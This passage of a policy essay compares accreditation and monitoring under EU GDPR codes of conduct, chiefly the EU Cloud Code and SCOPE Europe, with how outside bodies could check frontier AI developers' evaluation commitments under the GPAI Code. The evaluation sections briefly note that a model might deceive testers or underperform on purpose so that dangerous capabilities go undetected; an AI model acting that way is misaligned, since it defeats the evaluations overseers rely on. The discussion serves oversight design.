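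The code then condenses this text into two controls, each a single requirement that an assessor can check. Control 5.13.A requires the provider to have procedures for telling customers about data breaches "without undue delay" and by a suitable route. Control 5.13.B requires the provider to specify in the contract its notification duties and its measures for detecting, mitigating and reporting a breach. Throughout the code, "shall" and "must" mark binding requirements, while "should", "may" and "can" mark guidance. A provider may depart from the guidance if it achieves the same outcome by other means.

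Both controls appear with the same wording in the EU Cloud Code of Conduct's *Controls Catalogue* (2026), which providers fill in when they declare that a service adheres to the code. For 5.13.A, the provider answers yes or no when asked if it has suitable incident procedures. It then summarises the procedure, confirms how quickly it notifies customers and names the channels it uses, such as e-mail or a customer portal. For 5.13.B, it confirms that the contract contains the notification duties and lists the measures the contract includes.

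The instructions require specific answers. A provider that refers to its contract must identify the relevant provision, because finding it is not the monitoring body's job. Where a control requires documentation, the provider must describe the steps of the procedure and identify the document, for example by its file name and version. If the provider's answers remain unconvincing after follow-up questions, the monitoring body will stop the assessment and treat the service as non-compliant for the time being.

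Yet the code doesn't define "without undue delay" in hours. The phrase comes from the GDPR, and each provider chooses its own figure. The control is therefore only partly concrete by the EDPB's own standard, although regulators approved the code. The provider's answer partly makes up for this, because once a company has confirmed that it notifies customers within, say, 48 hours, an assessor can compare that figure with what happened in a real breach.

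### What a documented procedure can prove

Many of the code's controls have the same form as 5.13.A. Of the 30 controls in sections 5.7 to 5.14 of the catalogue, 14 require the provider to have a procedure, policy or guideline. Most of the others concern a contract term, a capability or a result.

An assessor can establish from a written procedure that the company has thought about the problem, made someone responsible and promised customers nothing that contradicts its internal rules. This is useful because a company without a procedure will probably handle its first breach badly. But the assessor can't tell from the document whether staff follow it. A provider could give excellent answers on 5.13.A even if it told customers about its last breach three weeks late, because none of the questions under that control covers past breaches.

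Accepting procedures is still reasonable, because a new applicant may never have had a breach and so have no results to show. Breaches also depend partly on attackers, so a rule against breaches would punish unlucky companies along with careless ones. For rare events, a rehearsal is often the best available evidence that a procedure works.

Results are easier to check when they occur routinely. Control 5.14.C requires the provider to return a customer's data in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format, so an assessor can request a sample file and open it. Control 5.14.F requires the provider to ensure storage media are securely wiped before reuse or disposal, but the questionnaire again asks about procedure, in this case whether the provider has one for wiping and disposal. The catalogue's introduction states that its questions do not replace the controls, so a provider that sells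 unwiped disks still breaks the code, but an assessor who relied on the questionnaire alone wouldn't find out.

One remedy is to require a record of each event as well as a procedure. A breach log would show when the provider discovered each breach and when it told the customer. The catalogue already takes this approach in 5.8.A, under which a provider must supply a screenshot or redacted copy of its record of processing activities.

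### Rewriting an AI evaluation commitment

The GPAI Code's rules on testing are also based on a legal duty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them to identify and mitigate systemic risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the Code singles out four categories of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation.

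An evaluation can easily miss what a model can do. The model may fail a task because the testers wrote a poor prompt, gave it no tools or stopped after one attempt. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the Code as requiring elicitation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". These methods must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test, and must match the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Possible methods include extra computing time, better tools and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

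A company's own framework can be more exact on some points. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needed a full assessment once it had four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so this example of a checkable trigger may not be its current rule.

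When it announced that version, Anthropic also reported some lapses under the previous one. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and in some tests it had not used standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance. Anyone with the test records could have found the first lapse by checking the dates, but finding the second required knowing which techniques the testers should have tried.

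The table combines the two texts into five controls for the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The fourfold increase and the six months are simplified from Anthropic's policy. The minimum of five attempts is modelled on a practice the Future of Life Institute found in developers' reports, of giving results over five attempts at a task in some CBRN tests. The rest of the wording is illustrative.

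| Part | Control | Evidence | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer shall evaluate each new model before release, and again after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months since the last evaluation. | Training records, release dates, date of the last evaluation | How to count better algorithms as extra computing power |
| Test | The developer shall run every test on a list it fixed before the evaluation began, and shall report all results. | Dated list, complete raw results | Whether the tests measure the help a weapon-maker would need |
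| Elicitation | The developer shall test a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, with a stated set of tools and at least five attempts at each task. | Test settings, transcripts, records of staff time | Whether a capable attacker could get more out of the model |
| Deadline | The developer shall send the results to the AI Office before release, with a list of all changes to the model since the test. | Receipt, release date, change log | Which changes are large enough to require a new test |
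| Decision rule | If the model reaches the threshold in force when the evaluation began, the developer shall not release it until named safeguards have passed a named test. | Dated framework, results, signed decision, release date | Whether the threshold marks an acceptable level of risk |

The deadline is the easiest of these to check. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that signatories must already give the AI Office a Model Report, covering their risk analysis and safeguards, before they place a model on the market. The list of later changes is needed because a developer may keep training a model after testing it, and the report would then describe a slightly different model from the one on sale.

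Rewriting helps most with a commitment's trigger, which sets when a developer must act. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had developers assess risks "at appropriate points along the entire model lifecycle", in particular before release. A monitor could hardly prove that a developer had missed an appropriate point. A time limit would be easier to check, because a monitor could prove, for example, that seven months had passed since the last evaluation.

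Unlike control 5.13.A, these five controls each require the developer to take a specific action that leaves a record. But passing every check would prove only that the developer ran the agreed tests as agreed and acted on the results. The tests could still miss the dangerous ability if they were badly chosen or if the model underperformed on purpose. A monitor should therefore certify that the developer kept its commitment, and should not describe the model as safe.

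### Terms that still need judgement

The final version of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognises that developers will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk with a less advanced method. The advantage of this wording is that the requirement rises as elicitation techniques improve, without anyone having to amend the text. But two competent assessors may disagree about what the state of the art is on a given day, and about whether a developer has conclusively ruled out a risk.

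The EU Cloud Code handles a similar difficulty in its security controls by requiring the measures in particular parts of ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, or in an equivalent standard that is no less protective. An assessor can look those measures up. Frontier AI testing has no comparably settled standard, so someone would have to maintain a dated list of elicitation techniques that every developer must at least try. The AI Office could do this, or a monitoring body could with the AI Office's agreement. Developers could still argue that a technique does not suit their model, but they would have to give their reasons in writing.

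"Acceptable risk" is harder to check, because more technical detail wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. The third draft of the GPAI Code committed signatories to keeping systemic risks "within acceptable levels", and under the safety framework approach, the developer sets the threshold itself. A monitor can verify that the developer set the threshold before seeing the results, applied it as written and did not release a model that exceeded it. But the monitor would overstep its role by deciding how much risk of a biological attack the public should bear. That decision belongs to a legislature or public authority, which could set a minimum standard for every developer's threshold.

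### The indicators that the GPAI Code dropped

The GPAI Code's drafters tried at one point to add measurements. The second draft, from December 2024, contained preliminary examples of key performance indicators, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Such indicators are meant to show how much a company did or how well it did it, whereas a control establishes whether the company did it at all.

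The third draft, three months later, contained no indicators. The chairs said not to expect any in the final text either, and that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* found that some of the former indicators in the copyright part had moved into the text of the measures themselves.

The chairs did not say exactly why they dropped the indicators, but the draft's general principles suggest a reason. They called for measures that were robust against circumvention and avoided "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". A proxy is something easy to count that stands in for what matters. For example, if the Code measured the number of evaluations per model, a developer could improve its score by running many easy ones.

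That objection is fair for crude indicators, but reporting duties are a weaker substitute than they may appear. A developer can write a long, honest report that can't be compared with last year's or with a competitor's. The five controls above avoid most of the problem with crude indicators because they set minimum requirements and don't reward a high count. A developer can still game them, for example by using a poor prompt for its five attempts at each task, so the evidence includes transcripts.

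### Changing the text later

Any text this specific will need frequent correction. Under the GDPR, the data protection authority has to approve changes to a code, and SRIW and SCOPE Europe asked in 2019 whether that included correcting a spelling mistake. Under a footnote in the European Data Protection Board's final guidelines, adding a new rule needs approval, but updating an organisation's name or making other minor changes that don't affect how the code operates does not.

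Despite the footnote, SRIW was still objecting in 2024 to EDPB review of minor updates, though it cites no example of such a review. The guidelines support its view on purely editorial changes. More interestingly, SRIW proposes that the national authority alone approve substantive changes if they are minor or merely follow a new court decision or EDPB guideline. The EDPB would review changes that are significant or might conflict with one of its earlier opinions. SRIW warns that code owners may otherwise put off useful clarifications, which is plausible given how long the first approval can take.

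An approved text can become outdated, as the cloud catalogue did. In January 2026 it still referred to ISO 27001's "control domain A16" on security incidents, using numbering from the standard's 2013 edition that a reorganisation abolished in 2022. The harm is small because an experienced assessor can work out which current requirements correspond to the old ones. It would be larger in frontier AI, where the outdated reference might be to a test that every new model passes.

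The cloud code reduces the problem by setting different rules for changing different parts of its text. In the EU Cloud Code of Conduct's 2020 version, changes to the sections on data protection, security and monitoring had to go through the GDPR approval procedure. The code owner had to show the authority any changes to the controls, and submit them for approval if their consultation found it necessary. It can revise the questionnaire more freely. The code's *Controls Catalogue* was revised within the code's version 2.11. The whole code was due for review at least every three years, or sooner if the monitoring body or two members of the steering board requested it.

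AI developers can change their own frameworks without outside approval. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required an evaluation every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The October 2024 version doubled the interval to six months. The change may have been reasonable, since a rushed evaluation can miss capabilities that a slower one would find, but it also meant that a model could improve for twice as long before Anthropic had to test it again. Outsiders could see the change only because the first policy specified an interval. If the policy had promised "regular" evaluations, Anthropic could have halved their frequency without revising the text.

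New York's rule that developers must publish and justify material changes within 30 days makes it harder to weaken a commitment quietly, and it avoids the long wait for approval. But a developer could still lower a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its reasons three weeks later. The rule also doesn't require the reasons to convince anyone.

The GPAI Code makes commitments harder to weaken, because no signatory can rewrite the common text alone. The AI Office may encourage and facilitate updates, but under the European Commission's third draft, an update would bind only the companies that signed it. A developer could therefore decline a stricter version, and a monitor might have to check different companies against different versions.

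For evaluation commitments, the cloud code's division seems a better model than a single procedure for every change. Thresholds and decision rules determine whether a dangerous model reaches the public, so a developer should need an outside body's approval to loosen them but be free to tighten them at once. Lists of tests and elicitation techniques have to change much faster, so advance notice with reasons should be enough for those. Under either procedure, a looser rule should cover only models whose evaluation has not yet begun. Otherwise a developer that dislikes a result can change the rule before deciding how to respond to the result.

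## Choosing and accrediting the monitoring body

Even a carefully worded code leaves doubtful cases that someone has to decide. The Belgian DPA's *Decision n° 05/2021 of 20 May 2021* (2021), which approved the EU Cloud Code, confirms that the monitoring body has the final say on whether a provider meets a control that leaves room for interpretation. For example, if a provider takes four days to tell a hospital about a data breach, the monitoring body decides whether that was "without undue delay". The code owner normally proposes the monitoring body, and the data protection authority decides whether to accredit it.

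### What an applicant has to prove

Each national authority writes its own accreditation requirements, and the EDPB comments on the draft. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *NL accreditation requirements for GDPR code of conduct monitoring bodies* (2021) lists what an applicant must meet in the Netherlands. The Belgian DPA's *Decision n° 06/2021 of 20 May 2021* (2021) describes how SCOPE Europe met similar requirements in Belgium.

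**Independence** comes first and takes up the most space. A Dutch applicant must disclose its legal and economic links to the code owner, the members and their industry. It must choose its own sanctions and be able to make decisions without another organisation's approval. Its funding rules fail the test if a member under investigation could stop paying to avoid a sanction, an example taken from the EDPB's *Opinion 9/2019 on the Austrian data protection supervisory authority draft accreditation requirements* (2019). Austria's draft had concentrated on ties between the monitor's decision-makers and the companies they would check. The EDPB asked Austria to cover legal structure, funding, organisation and accountability as well, since a monitor whose staff have no such ties can still depend on the members for its income.

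**Expertise** means knowledge of data protection, of the sector and of auditing. SCOPE Europe satisfied the Belgian authority with a team that included certified data protection officers and auditors and had experience in legal practice and IT security auditing. No single employee needed all of these skills, because the authority judged the body as a whole.

The applicant also has to show that its procedures cover a member's whole time in the code. Under the Dutch requirements, it must check a company's eligibility before admitting it, examine members regularly and in response to specific events, and document its findings. It must have a public complaints procedure that provides a reply or progress report within three months, and keep a record of all complaints that the authority can inspect at any time.

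Austria's draft had no rules on **conflicts of interest** until the EDPB asked for some. SCOPE Europe's arrangements in Belgium are fairly strict. Its staff may not also work for a code member, even unpaid. Former employees of a member may not assess that company for three years, and nobody may both assess a service and handle a complaint about it. Employees have a contractual right to reject any decision that might improperly influence the monitoring, without being penalized at work.

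The applicant needs resources in proportion to the number and size of the members and the risks of what they do. In the Netherlands, the applicant must be a legal entity, or a defined part of one, established in the European Economic Area, and must show how it would pay a fine for failing to do its job.

Most of the evidence for accreditation consists of organisation charts, job descriptions, contracts and written procedures. SCOPE Europe's accreditation also rests partly on promises, such as to set up internal training and to review each year whether information passes too freely between its units. Like many of the cloud code's controls, the accreditation requirements test procedures rather than results, so accreditation is better evidence that a monitor is well designed than that it monitors well. The later reviews therefore matter more than the initial decision to accredit.

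### Where national requirements differ

The national lists have nearly identical headings because they all derive from Article 41 and the same EDPB guidelines. They differ in detail, and one of the differences is important.

In the Netherlands and Belgium, accreditation has no end date. Under the Belgian DPA's *Beslissing nr. 01/2020* (2020), a body stays accredited until the authority finds that it no longer meets the criteria. The Dutch authority may review a monitor whenever it sees a risk, and always does so after a substantial change to the monitor's ability to work independently and effectively. Italy accredited the monitor of its consumer credit code for five years and ruled out renewal, according to the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Delibera Garante privacy 6 ottobre 2022 n. 324* (2022).

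The non-renewable Italian term directly addresses a danger the EDPB had described, that a monitor might go easy on those it monitors for fear of losing its appointment. A body that cannot be reappointed has nothing to gain by pleasing them. But the credit industry will need a newly accredited monitor in late 2027, just when the first has five years of experience, and the first accreditation took a long time to arrange.

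The required qualifications also vary by country. Austria's draft required excellent knowledge of data protection plus either a relevant degree or at least five years of relevant experience, up to two of which could be in another field. The Dutch requirements don't specify a number of years and accept diplomas, certificates or proof of experience. A very capable but self-taught team might therefore find it easier to get accredited in the Netherlands than in Austria.

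Germany's authorities have a joint set of requirements, which the EDPB's register lists as a single entry. SRIW, SCOPE Europe's parent association, warns that in a federal country the authorities of different states may interpret and apply the same requirements differently, so the meaning of a phrase may depend on which state is responsible. An applicant in the Netherlands can ask the authority that will decide its case what a phrase means, because a single authority both writes and applies the requirements there.

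### Who monitors the codes

The EDPB's register names the monitor of each code, and the monitors vary. SCOPE Europe specialises in monitoring codes, so it can reuse its staff and procedures from one code to the next, although Belgium and the Netherlands each evaluated it separately, according to its *4 years of accreditation*. Specialising also makes its income depend on there being codes to monitor and companies willing to join them.

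KPMG Advisory, a consultancy, monitors compliance with the Polish Hospital Federation's code. A large firm has experienced auditors and depends little on any one hospital's fee, so it can be strict. But it may want to sell the same hospital other services, which could be worth far more than the monitoring. The Dutch requirements prohibit a monitor from providing members with services that would harm its independence, but which services those are is open to argument.

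Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch electricity and gas network operators, both owns its sector's code and monitors it. An association knows its industry thoroughly, and using it as the monitor avoids the cost of a second organisation. However, it also exists to serve the companies it would have to punish. Dutch rules allow internal monitors if they can prove that they work separately, for example through information barriers, their own reporting lines or, where appropriate, a different name and logo. Information barriers and separate reporting lines can make a real difference to independence. A new logo may help complainants find the right office, but it doesn't make the monitor more independent.

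Spain's advertising code belongs to AUTOCONTROL, the advertising industry's self-regulation association, and AUTOCONTROL's Advertising Jury monitors compliance with it. A jury suits complaints where the evidence is public, as it usually is with an advertisement. It seems less suited to finding breaches that outsiders can't see, such as a company keeping data for too long.

Austrian accountants can choose from three monitors listed in the EDPB's register: DSGVO-ZT, Austrian Standards plus and IDR Datenschutz-Compliance. Competition should hold down prices, and the code would survive if one monitor failed, but firms can also look for the most lenient monitor. The EDPB anticipated part of this problem in its Austrian opinion, suggesting that a code with several monitors should itself define the expertise they all need, though monitors with the same expertise may still differ in strictness. Austrian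 Standards plus also monitors a code for direct marketing, which makes it less dependent on keeping accountants happy.

The German notaries' code, like the other codes for public bodies, has no monitor. This avoids the risk of a captured monitor, and the notaries pay no monitoring fees, but the data protection authority has to find any breaches itself.

The register lists the monitoring bodies but does not show how well they monitor. None of these arrangements has a published record of detected violations that would allow a fair comparison with the others, so arguments for or against each depend mostly on the incentives it creates.

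### SCOPE Europe's two jobs

The EU Cloud CoC (2025) describes SCOPE Europe on its website as "the Code's Secretariat and Monitoring Body". SCOPE Europe also submitted the code to the Belgian authority for approval. The code belongs to its General Assembly, which consists of cloud providers, and providers that want to join apply to the assembly at SCOPE Europe's address.

The jobs of secretariat and monitor conflict. A secretariat helps a code grow, and the anniversary notice celebrates more than 1,700 adherent services. A monitor has to reject services that don't qualify and remove those that stop qualifying, which reduces the total. The Belgian accreditation decision sets out safeguards against pressure from SRIW, members and the code owner, but does not discuss the secretariat. It does require the Head of Monitoring to take part in every decision related to monitoring, which should give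 some protection against pressure from colleagues concerned about recruitment.

Cloud providers supply the money. Under SCOPE Europe's *EU Cloud CoC Pricelist* (2024), a large provider pays 15,000 euros a year for membership, plus 4,000 euros for the first assessment of a service and 3,000 euros for each annual renewal. Up to 15 services that share the same infrastructure and contract terms can be assessed as one "family" for the price of one service. The next five services in the family cost 140 euros each, which only makes sense if the monitor can rely on what it learned about the others. A large provider with a single family of up to 15 services therefore pays 19,000 euros in its first year and 18,000 euros in each later year. Small companies pay 1,500 euros for membership without voting rights, but the same price for assessments.

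The flat membership fee helps SCOPE Europe, the monitor, stay independent, because losing the world's largest cloud company would cost it no more in membership fees than losing any other large provider. But assessment fees rise with the number of services, which gives SCOPE Europe a reason to keep companies with many services.

Members also influence the prices. The General Assembly sets the membership fee. SCOPE Europe can set its own standard monitoring fees, but it must consult the assembly before adopting them. For the Dutch Data Pro Code, SCOPE Europe agrees the price list with the code owner, under its *Code Specific Procedures*. Neither arrangement lets an individual company bargain over the fee for its own assessment, and the Belgian authority counted the common price list as a safeguard. But companies that found inspections too thorough could, as a group, resist the fees needed to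 pay for them.

The strongest protection is in the membership contract. The EU Cloud CoC's *Contract* sets a minimum membership of 24 months and a notice period of 18 months, during which the company must keep paying. If SCOPE Europe reprimanded a provider in January and the provider resigned the same day, it would still owe fees until July of the following year. SCOPE Europe also requires advance payment for certain services. Under its *Price List Data Pro Code*, it will not begin a company's first assessment until the company has paid, so the company can't withhold the fee while waiting for the result. These terms give a company almost no leverage from a sudden threat to leave. They protect less against the slower risk that a monitor known for severity will attract fewer new members.

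The Belgian authority accepted that no current or future member of the cloud code is a member or shareholder of SCOPE Europe. But SCOPE Europe's main shareholder, SRIW, is an association with members of its own. Alibaba Cloud, which had worked with SRIW on the cloud code, joined SRIW on 18 August 2020 (SRIW, 2020), six days before SCOPE Europe applied for accreditation. SRIW's chairman at the time was the head of data privacy at Deutsche Telekom, which also sells cloud services.

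More recent figures from Germany's lobbying register, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Selbstregulierung Informationswirtschaft e.V* (2026), show that SRIW had 16 members in June 2026 and received between 200,001 and 210,000 euros in membership fees in 2025. Deutsche Telekom was the only member to pay more than 10,000 euros and more than a tenth of the total. A rule against members owning the monitor is therefore easy to satisfy while companies from the same industry fund the monitor's owner. The figures don't prove that any company influenced an assessment, and the safeguards in SCOPE Europe's staff contracts are meant to keep SRIW's members out of such decisions.

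### How long accreditation takes

A code for private companies needs an accredited monitor before it can work fully, but authorities do not always finish both decisions together.

| Code | Approval of the code | Accreditation of its monitor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cloud Code | 20 May 2021 | 20 May 2021 | None |
| Data Pro Code | By April 2021 | 2023 | At least 20 months |
| Italian credit information code | 12 September 2019 | 6 October 2022 | Just over three years |

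The Belgian authority approved the cloud code and accredited its monitoring body, SCOPE Europe, on the same day, but the accreditation took nearly nine months of work. SCOPE Europe applied on 24 August 2020, a month before Belgium adopted its final requirements, and sent a revised application in April 2021 at the authority's request. The authority ran the two procedures side by side and signed both decisions the day after the EDPB adopted its opinion on the code.

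On 6 November 2018, the Dutch association Nederland ICT, now called NLdigital, asked the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens to approve its code, according to the authority's *Besluit inzake de verklaring omtrent Gedragscode Data Pro Code van Nederland ICT* (2021). The authority approved the code on condition that a monitoring body gained accreditation, which was impossible at first because the Dutch accreditation requirements took effect only in March 2021. NLdigital approached SCOPE Europe to do the monitoring, and SCOPE Europe was accredited in 2023, more than four years after NLdigital first asked for approval.

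Italy's delay has a similar origin. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Codice di condotta per i sistemi informativi gestiti da soggetti privati*, Europe did not yet have uniform accreditation criteria when the Italian authority approved the credit code in 2019. Italy published its requirements in mid-2020, but the code's owners did not formally apply until 20 July 2022, after what the authority called a complex dialogue with its staff. The decision then took eleven weeks, so the time from application to decision leaves out most of the delay.

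The operators of Italy's credit databases were supposed to follow the code while they waited for an accredited monitor, as the credit bureau CRIF (2019) told its users. These databases affect whether people can get a loan, yet for three years no accredited body checked that operators were following the code. The public authority could still enforce the GDPR itself, so people had some protection.

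Italy later avoided the problem by approving a telemarketing code and accrediting its monitor in one decision, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Approvazione del codice di condotta in materia di telemarketing e teleselling* (2024). By then the accreditation requirements had existed for almost four years, and much of the early delay seems to have come from going first. That doesn't fully explain the delays, since EUCROF's clinical research code became fully operational in January 2026, sixteen months after its approval.

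### The monitors' complaints

SRIW accepts that national administrative law has to differ but sees no reason for the substance of accreditation to differ. A body that monitors codes in several countries has to prove much the same thing repeatedly, in different forms and sometimes in translation. SRIW reports that this causes significant delays and makes it harder to offer small firms affordable monitoring. It wants one set of substantive requirements across Europe.

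SCOPE Europe would save money under such a reform, but the argument is sound, because an applicant that is independent of a cloud company in Belgium is also independent of it in other member states. The Dutch and Italian authorities have also endorsed the general aim, stating in their decisions that the need for a monitor should not become an obstacle to codes.

This argument supports making the requirements uniform, not easing them. Without the EDPB's intervention, Austria might have accredited monitors under rules that did not mention conflicts of interest. Customers cannot watch an assessment, and most codes have only one monitor, so a careless monitor will not lose business to a better one. The authority's scrutiny at accreditation therefore has to provide much of the discipline that competition or reputation provides elsewhere. If Europe adopted a single list, it would do better to start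 from the strictest sensible provisions, such as the three-year rule for former employees, than from those that all the national lists share.

SRIW also complains about liability. A monitor must publish a register of the companies or services that follow the code, and people with no contract with the monitor rely on it. Suppose a hospital picks a cloud provider from the register, the provider turns out to have had terrible security all along, and the hospital loses its patients' records. SRIW says it is unclear how far the monitor would be liable to the hospital, and asks for a legal cap on liability like the one it says auditors have in other fields.

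SRIW says that monitors can't foresee the extent of their liability, not that it is already unlimited. That uncertainty is still a serious problem for a small organisation that has to buy insurance. SRIW adds that a cap on liability would support independence, which is plausible, because a monitor facing an unpredictable lawsuit may prefer to be part of a larger group with its own interests. But the possibility of being sued is one of the few things that make a careless assessment expensive for the monitor. Capping liability for ordinary mistakes, but not for knowingly or recklessly listing an unfit service, would preserve most of the deterrent and make the risk insurable.

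### Who could monitor AI developers

In Europe, a private monitor could assist the AI Office but not take over its exclusive powers. It could play a larger role in checking promises that go beyond the law, or in an American state that chose to accredit verifiers. The candidates are specialist evaluation organisations such as METR, the large audit firms, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and each would meet some of the GDPR's accreditation criteria but struggle with others.

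Evaluation organisations know how to find out what a model can do, which is the rarest qualification. But many are small, and monitoring also involves checking eligibility, handling complaints and keeping records for years. Audit firms can already do those things and carry insurance, but few of their staff could judge whether a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities was any good. They also buy AI models and advise clients on using them, so their relationship with a developer may be worth much more than an audit fee. A government institute needs no fees from developers and can handle classified information, but its government may want the country's AI companies to succeed, or be one of their customers.

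If Europe copied the Dutch requirements, neither METR, which is American, nor the AI Security Institute, which is British, could be accredited without an establishment in the European Economic Area. But the Dutch rules also allow a monitor to subcontract some of its tasks if the subcontractor meets the relevant requirements on independence, expertise and procedures. The monitor remains responsible for the work. A European audit firm could therefore run the monitoring and hire a specialist organisation for the capability tests. This looks more promising than expecting any one candidate to do everything.

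An assessor needs much deeper access than a GDPR monitor does. To check the evaluation controls proposed in the previous section, the assessor would need the developer's raw records and the tested version of the model, not just a summary. The assessor could review the most sensitive material on the company's premises and take nothing away.

Some of that material would also require a security clearance, because someone who judges a test about nerve agents may need classified information. National governments grant clearances, usually to their own citizens first. A clearance requirement would therefore give a government an indirect veto over who may monitor, and might exclude many of the best researchers in an international field. It would be better to require clearance only for the few people who assess the weapons tests. The rest of the team could check dates, records and decisions without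 it.

AI monitors would depend on developers for access, a problem that GDPR requirements barely address. The cloud code can make a resigning member pay for another 18 months, but an AI developer could keep paying its fees and become slow to provide models, documents or engineers. An evaluator that has criticised one release might get two days with the next instead of three weeks. Accreditation for AI monitors should therefore require contracts that fix the amount of access in advance and still apply after a developer resigns, as SCOPE Europe's contracts do for fees.

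Funding would still be a problem. If all 26 signatories of the GPAI Code paid what a large cloud provider pays in its first year, the monitor would receive 494,000 euros. That might support a handful of specialists, who would have to examine very complex AI systems. Adequate monitoring would cost many times more, and most of the cost would fall on the few developers whose models pose systemic risk, so the monitor would depend heavily on each one's fees.

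One remedy is for the regulator to collect the fees and assign the monitor, so that a developer can't choose a lenient monitor or punish a strict one. Under GDPR codes, the industry chooses its monitor and the authority only approves the choice. That arrangement seems unwise for an industry of ten developers, each of which could hire the monitor's entire staff.

Hiring can also compromise a monitor's independence. People move frequently between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate them, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to assess it leniently. Belgium's three-year rule would bar a developer's former employee from assessing that developer but not others, so an AI monitor could adopt the rule and still employ that person. But the safeguards listed in SCOPE Europe's accreditation cover only past and present jobs. An AI monitor would also need to bar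 its assessors from holding shares in any developer it assesses and from joining a developer soon after assessing it. The rule on shares is particularly important because AI companies pay many of their employees partly in stock, which they may keep for years after leaving.

Liability would also differ, because no evaluation organisation could pay for the damage from a biological attack, whether or not the law capped what it owed. A cap would make the monitor insurable while taking little from victims, who could not have recovered their losses from it anyway. The threat of losing accreditation would probably do more than the threat of a lawsuit to keep the monitor careful.

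### Proposals to license AI verifiers

The best-known early bill was California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. It would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. As first drafted, it gave a certified developer a defence against some civil claims if its model later injured someone or damaged property. The bill did not become law that year.

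The proposal resembles Article 41 in that a public official vets private checkers, who then vet companies. But it offers companies a much larger reward, because membership of a GDPR code gives a company no defence against claims by people it has harmed. Supporters of legal protection can reply that hardly any developer would volunteer without it, and the Data Pro Code's membership of 21 companies lends this some support.

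The developer would benefit greatly from the protection and would also be paying for the certificate. If several verifiers competed, as the Austrian accountants' monitors do, a developer could pick the one most likely to certify it. An injured person might then lose a good claim because of an assessment they had no part in. A smaller incentive, such as fewer routine information requests from the regulator, would attract fewer companies but do less damage when a verifier made a mistake.

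The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants to establish what a good audit involves but does not plan to carry out audits itself. Its January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for outside auditors with deep and secure access to companies' non-public information. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from short audits with limited access to continuous checks designed to withstand deliberate deception by the developer.

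With a graded scale, an authority could accredit a body for simple audits now and for harder ones once it has the staff and secure facilities. Readers of a certificate would also know roughly how thorough the audit was, provided developers did not advertise the lowest level as if it were the highest. The main objection is that the science of testing is unsettled, so an accredited auditor may lend authority to tests that miss the danger. This objection is weaker if the certificate covers only whether the developer kept its commitments.

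California has gone furthest in legislation, with its September 2026 laws on verification organisations and AI auditors. Developers apparently have no duty to use either, so it is not yet clear whether they will pay for this scrutiny.

GDPR codes in Italy and the Netherlands had to wait for monitors partly because nobody had written the accreditation requirements. California would therefore do well to publish its detailed criteria long before the 2029 deadline for its registry of auditors. It should also decide who pays the verifiers before the first ones are designated, because verifiers and their clients will have an interest in keeping whatever arrangement they start with.

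## Checking whether a company keeps its commitments

Once accredited, a monitor has to check whether members do what they promised. Under the EU Cloud Code, SCOPE Europe does this mostly by reading documents and answers that the cloud provider supplies. Until recently, most outsiders who wanted to check AI developers had even less information, because they could read only what the companies chose to publish.

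### From declaration to public register

Suppose a company wants the EU Cloud Code of Conduct to cover a cloud database it sells to hospitals. Under the code's 2020 text, the company first joins the code's General Assembly and then submits a declaration of adherence. The declaration names the service and includes a legally binding statement that the service meets every requirement. The company can't choose which parts of the code apply to the database.

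Under the SCOPE Europe procedures of April 2021, the monitoring body then establishes exactly what it is assessing, including the service's public name, the contract customers sign and the version of the technical set-up. The provider explains how it meets each control. SCOPE Europe selects some controls for closer examination, looking for those that reflect the riskiest processing and those where a failure would suggest wider problems. It requests samples for these controls and asks follow-up questions, which the provider normally has two weeks to answer.

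If the answers seem inconsistent or false, SCOPE Europe can demand an independent report at the provider's expense. It has to decide within 30 working days of receiving all the relevant information, so a disorganised applicant can wait much longer. A provider that fails can pay to submit a revised declaration or challenge the decision before a complaints panel.

A service that passes goes into a public register with the date of verification, the level of compliance, the assessment report and a due date for renewal. SCOPE Europe reviews the service every twelve months. A review need not cover every control, but successive reviews must eventually cover them all. A significant change to the service, a complaint, a critical media report or an anonymous tip triggers an earlier review, and SCOPE Europe may carry out a full assessment at any time.

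In practice, assessments don't seem to follow the twelve-month interval strictly. In November 2026, the EU Cloud CoC register listed Strada's latest assessment as September 2026 and its next renewal as December. Dropbox had an assessment in July and a renewal due on 31 December. Most likely, both renewals finished months late and the next due dates stayed on the original schedule, though an unscheduled review could produce the same dates. SCOPE Europe's *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (2025) for the German provider T-Systems fits this pattern, since SCOPE Europe approved it in December 2025 and it was valid only until March 2026. By November, T-Systems was no longer in the register, which does not give a reason.

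The database company PingCAP was still in the register more than ten weeks after its due date of 27 August, with the note "Renewal in progress". Removing a provider while the monitor finishes its work would be harsh, but a hospital that looks only for the company's name would not notice that the last verification had expired.

### Three levels of evidence

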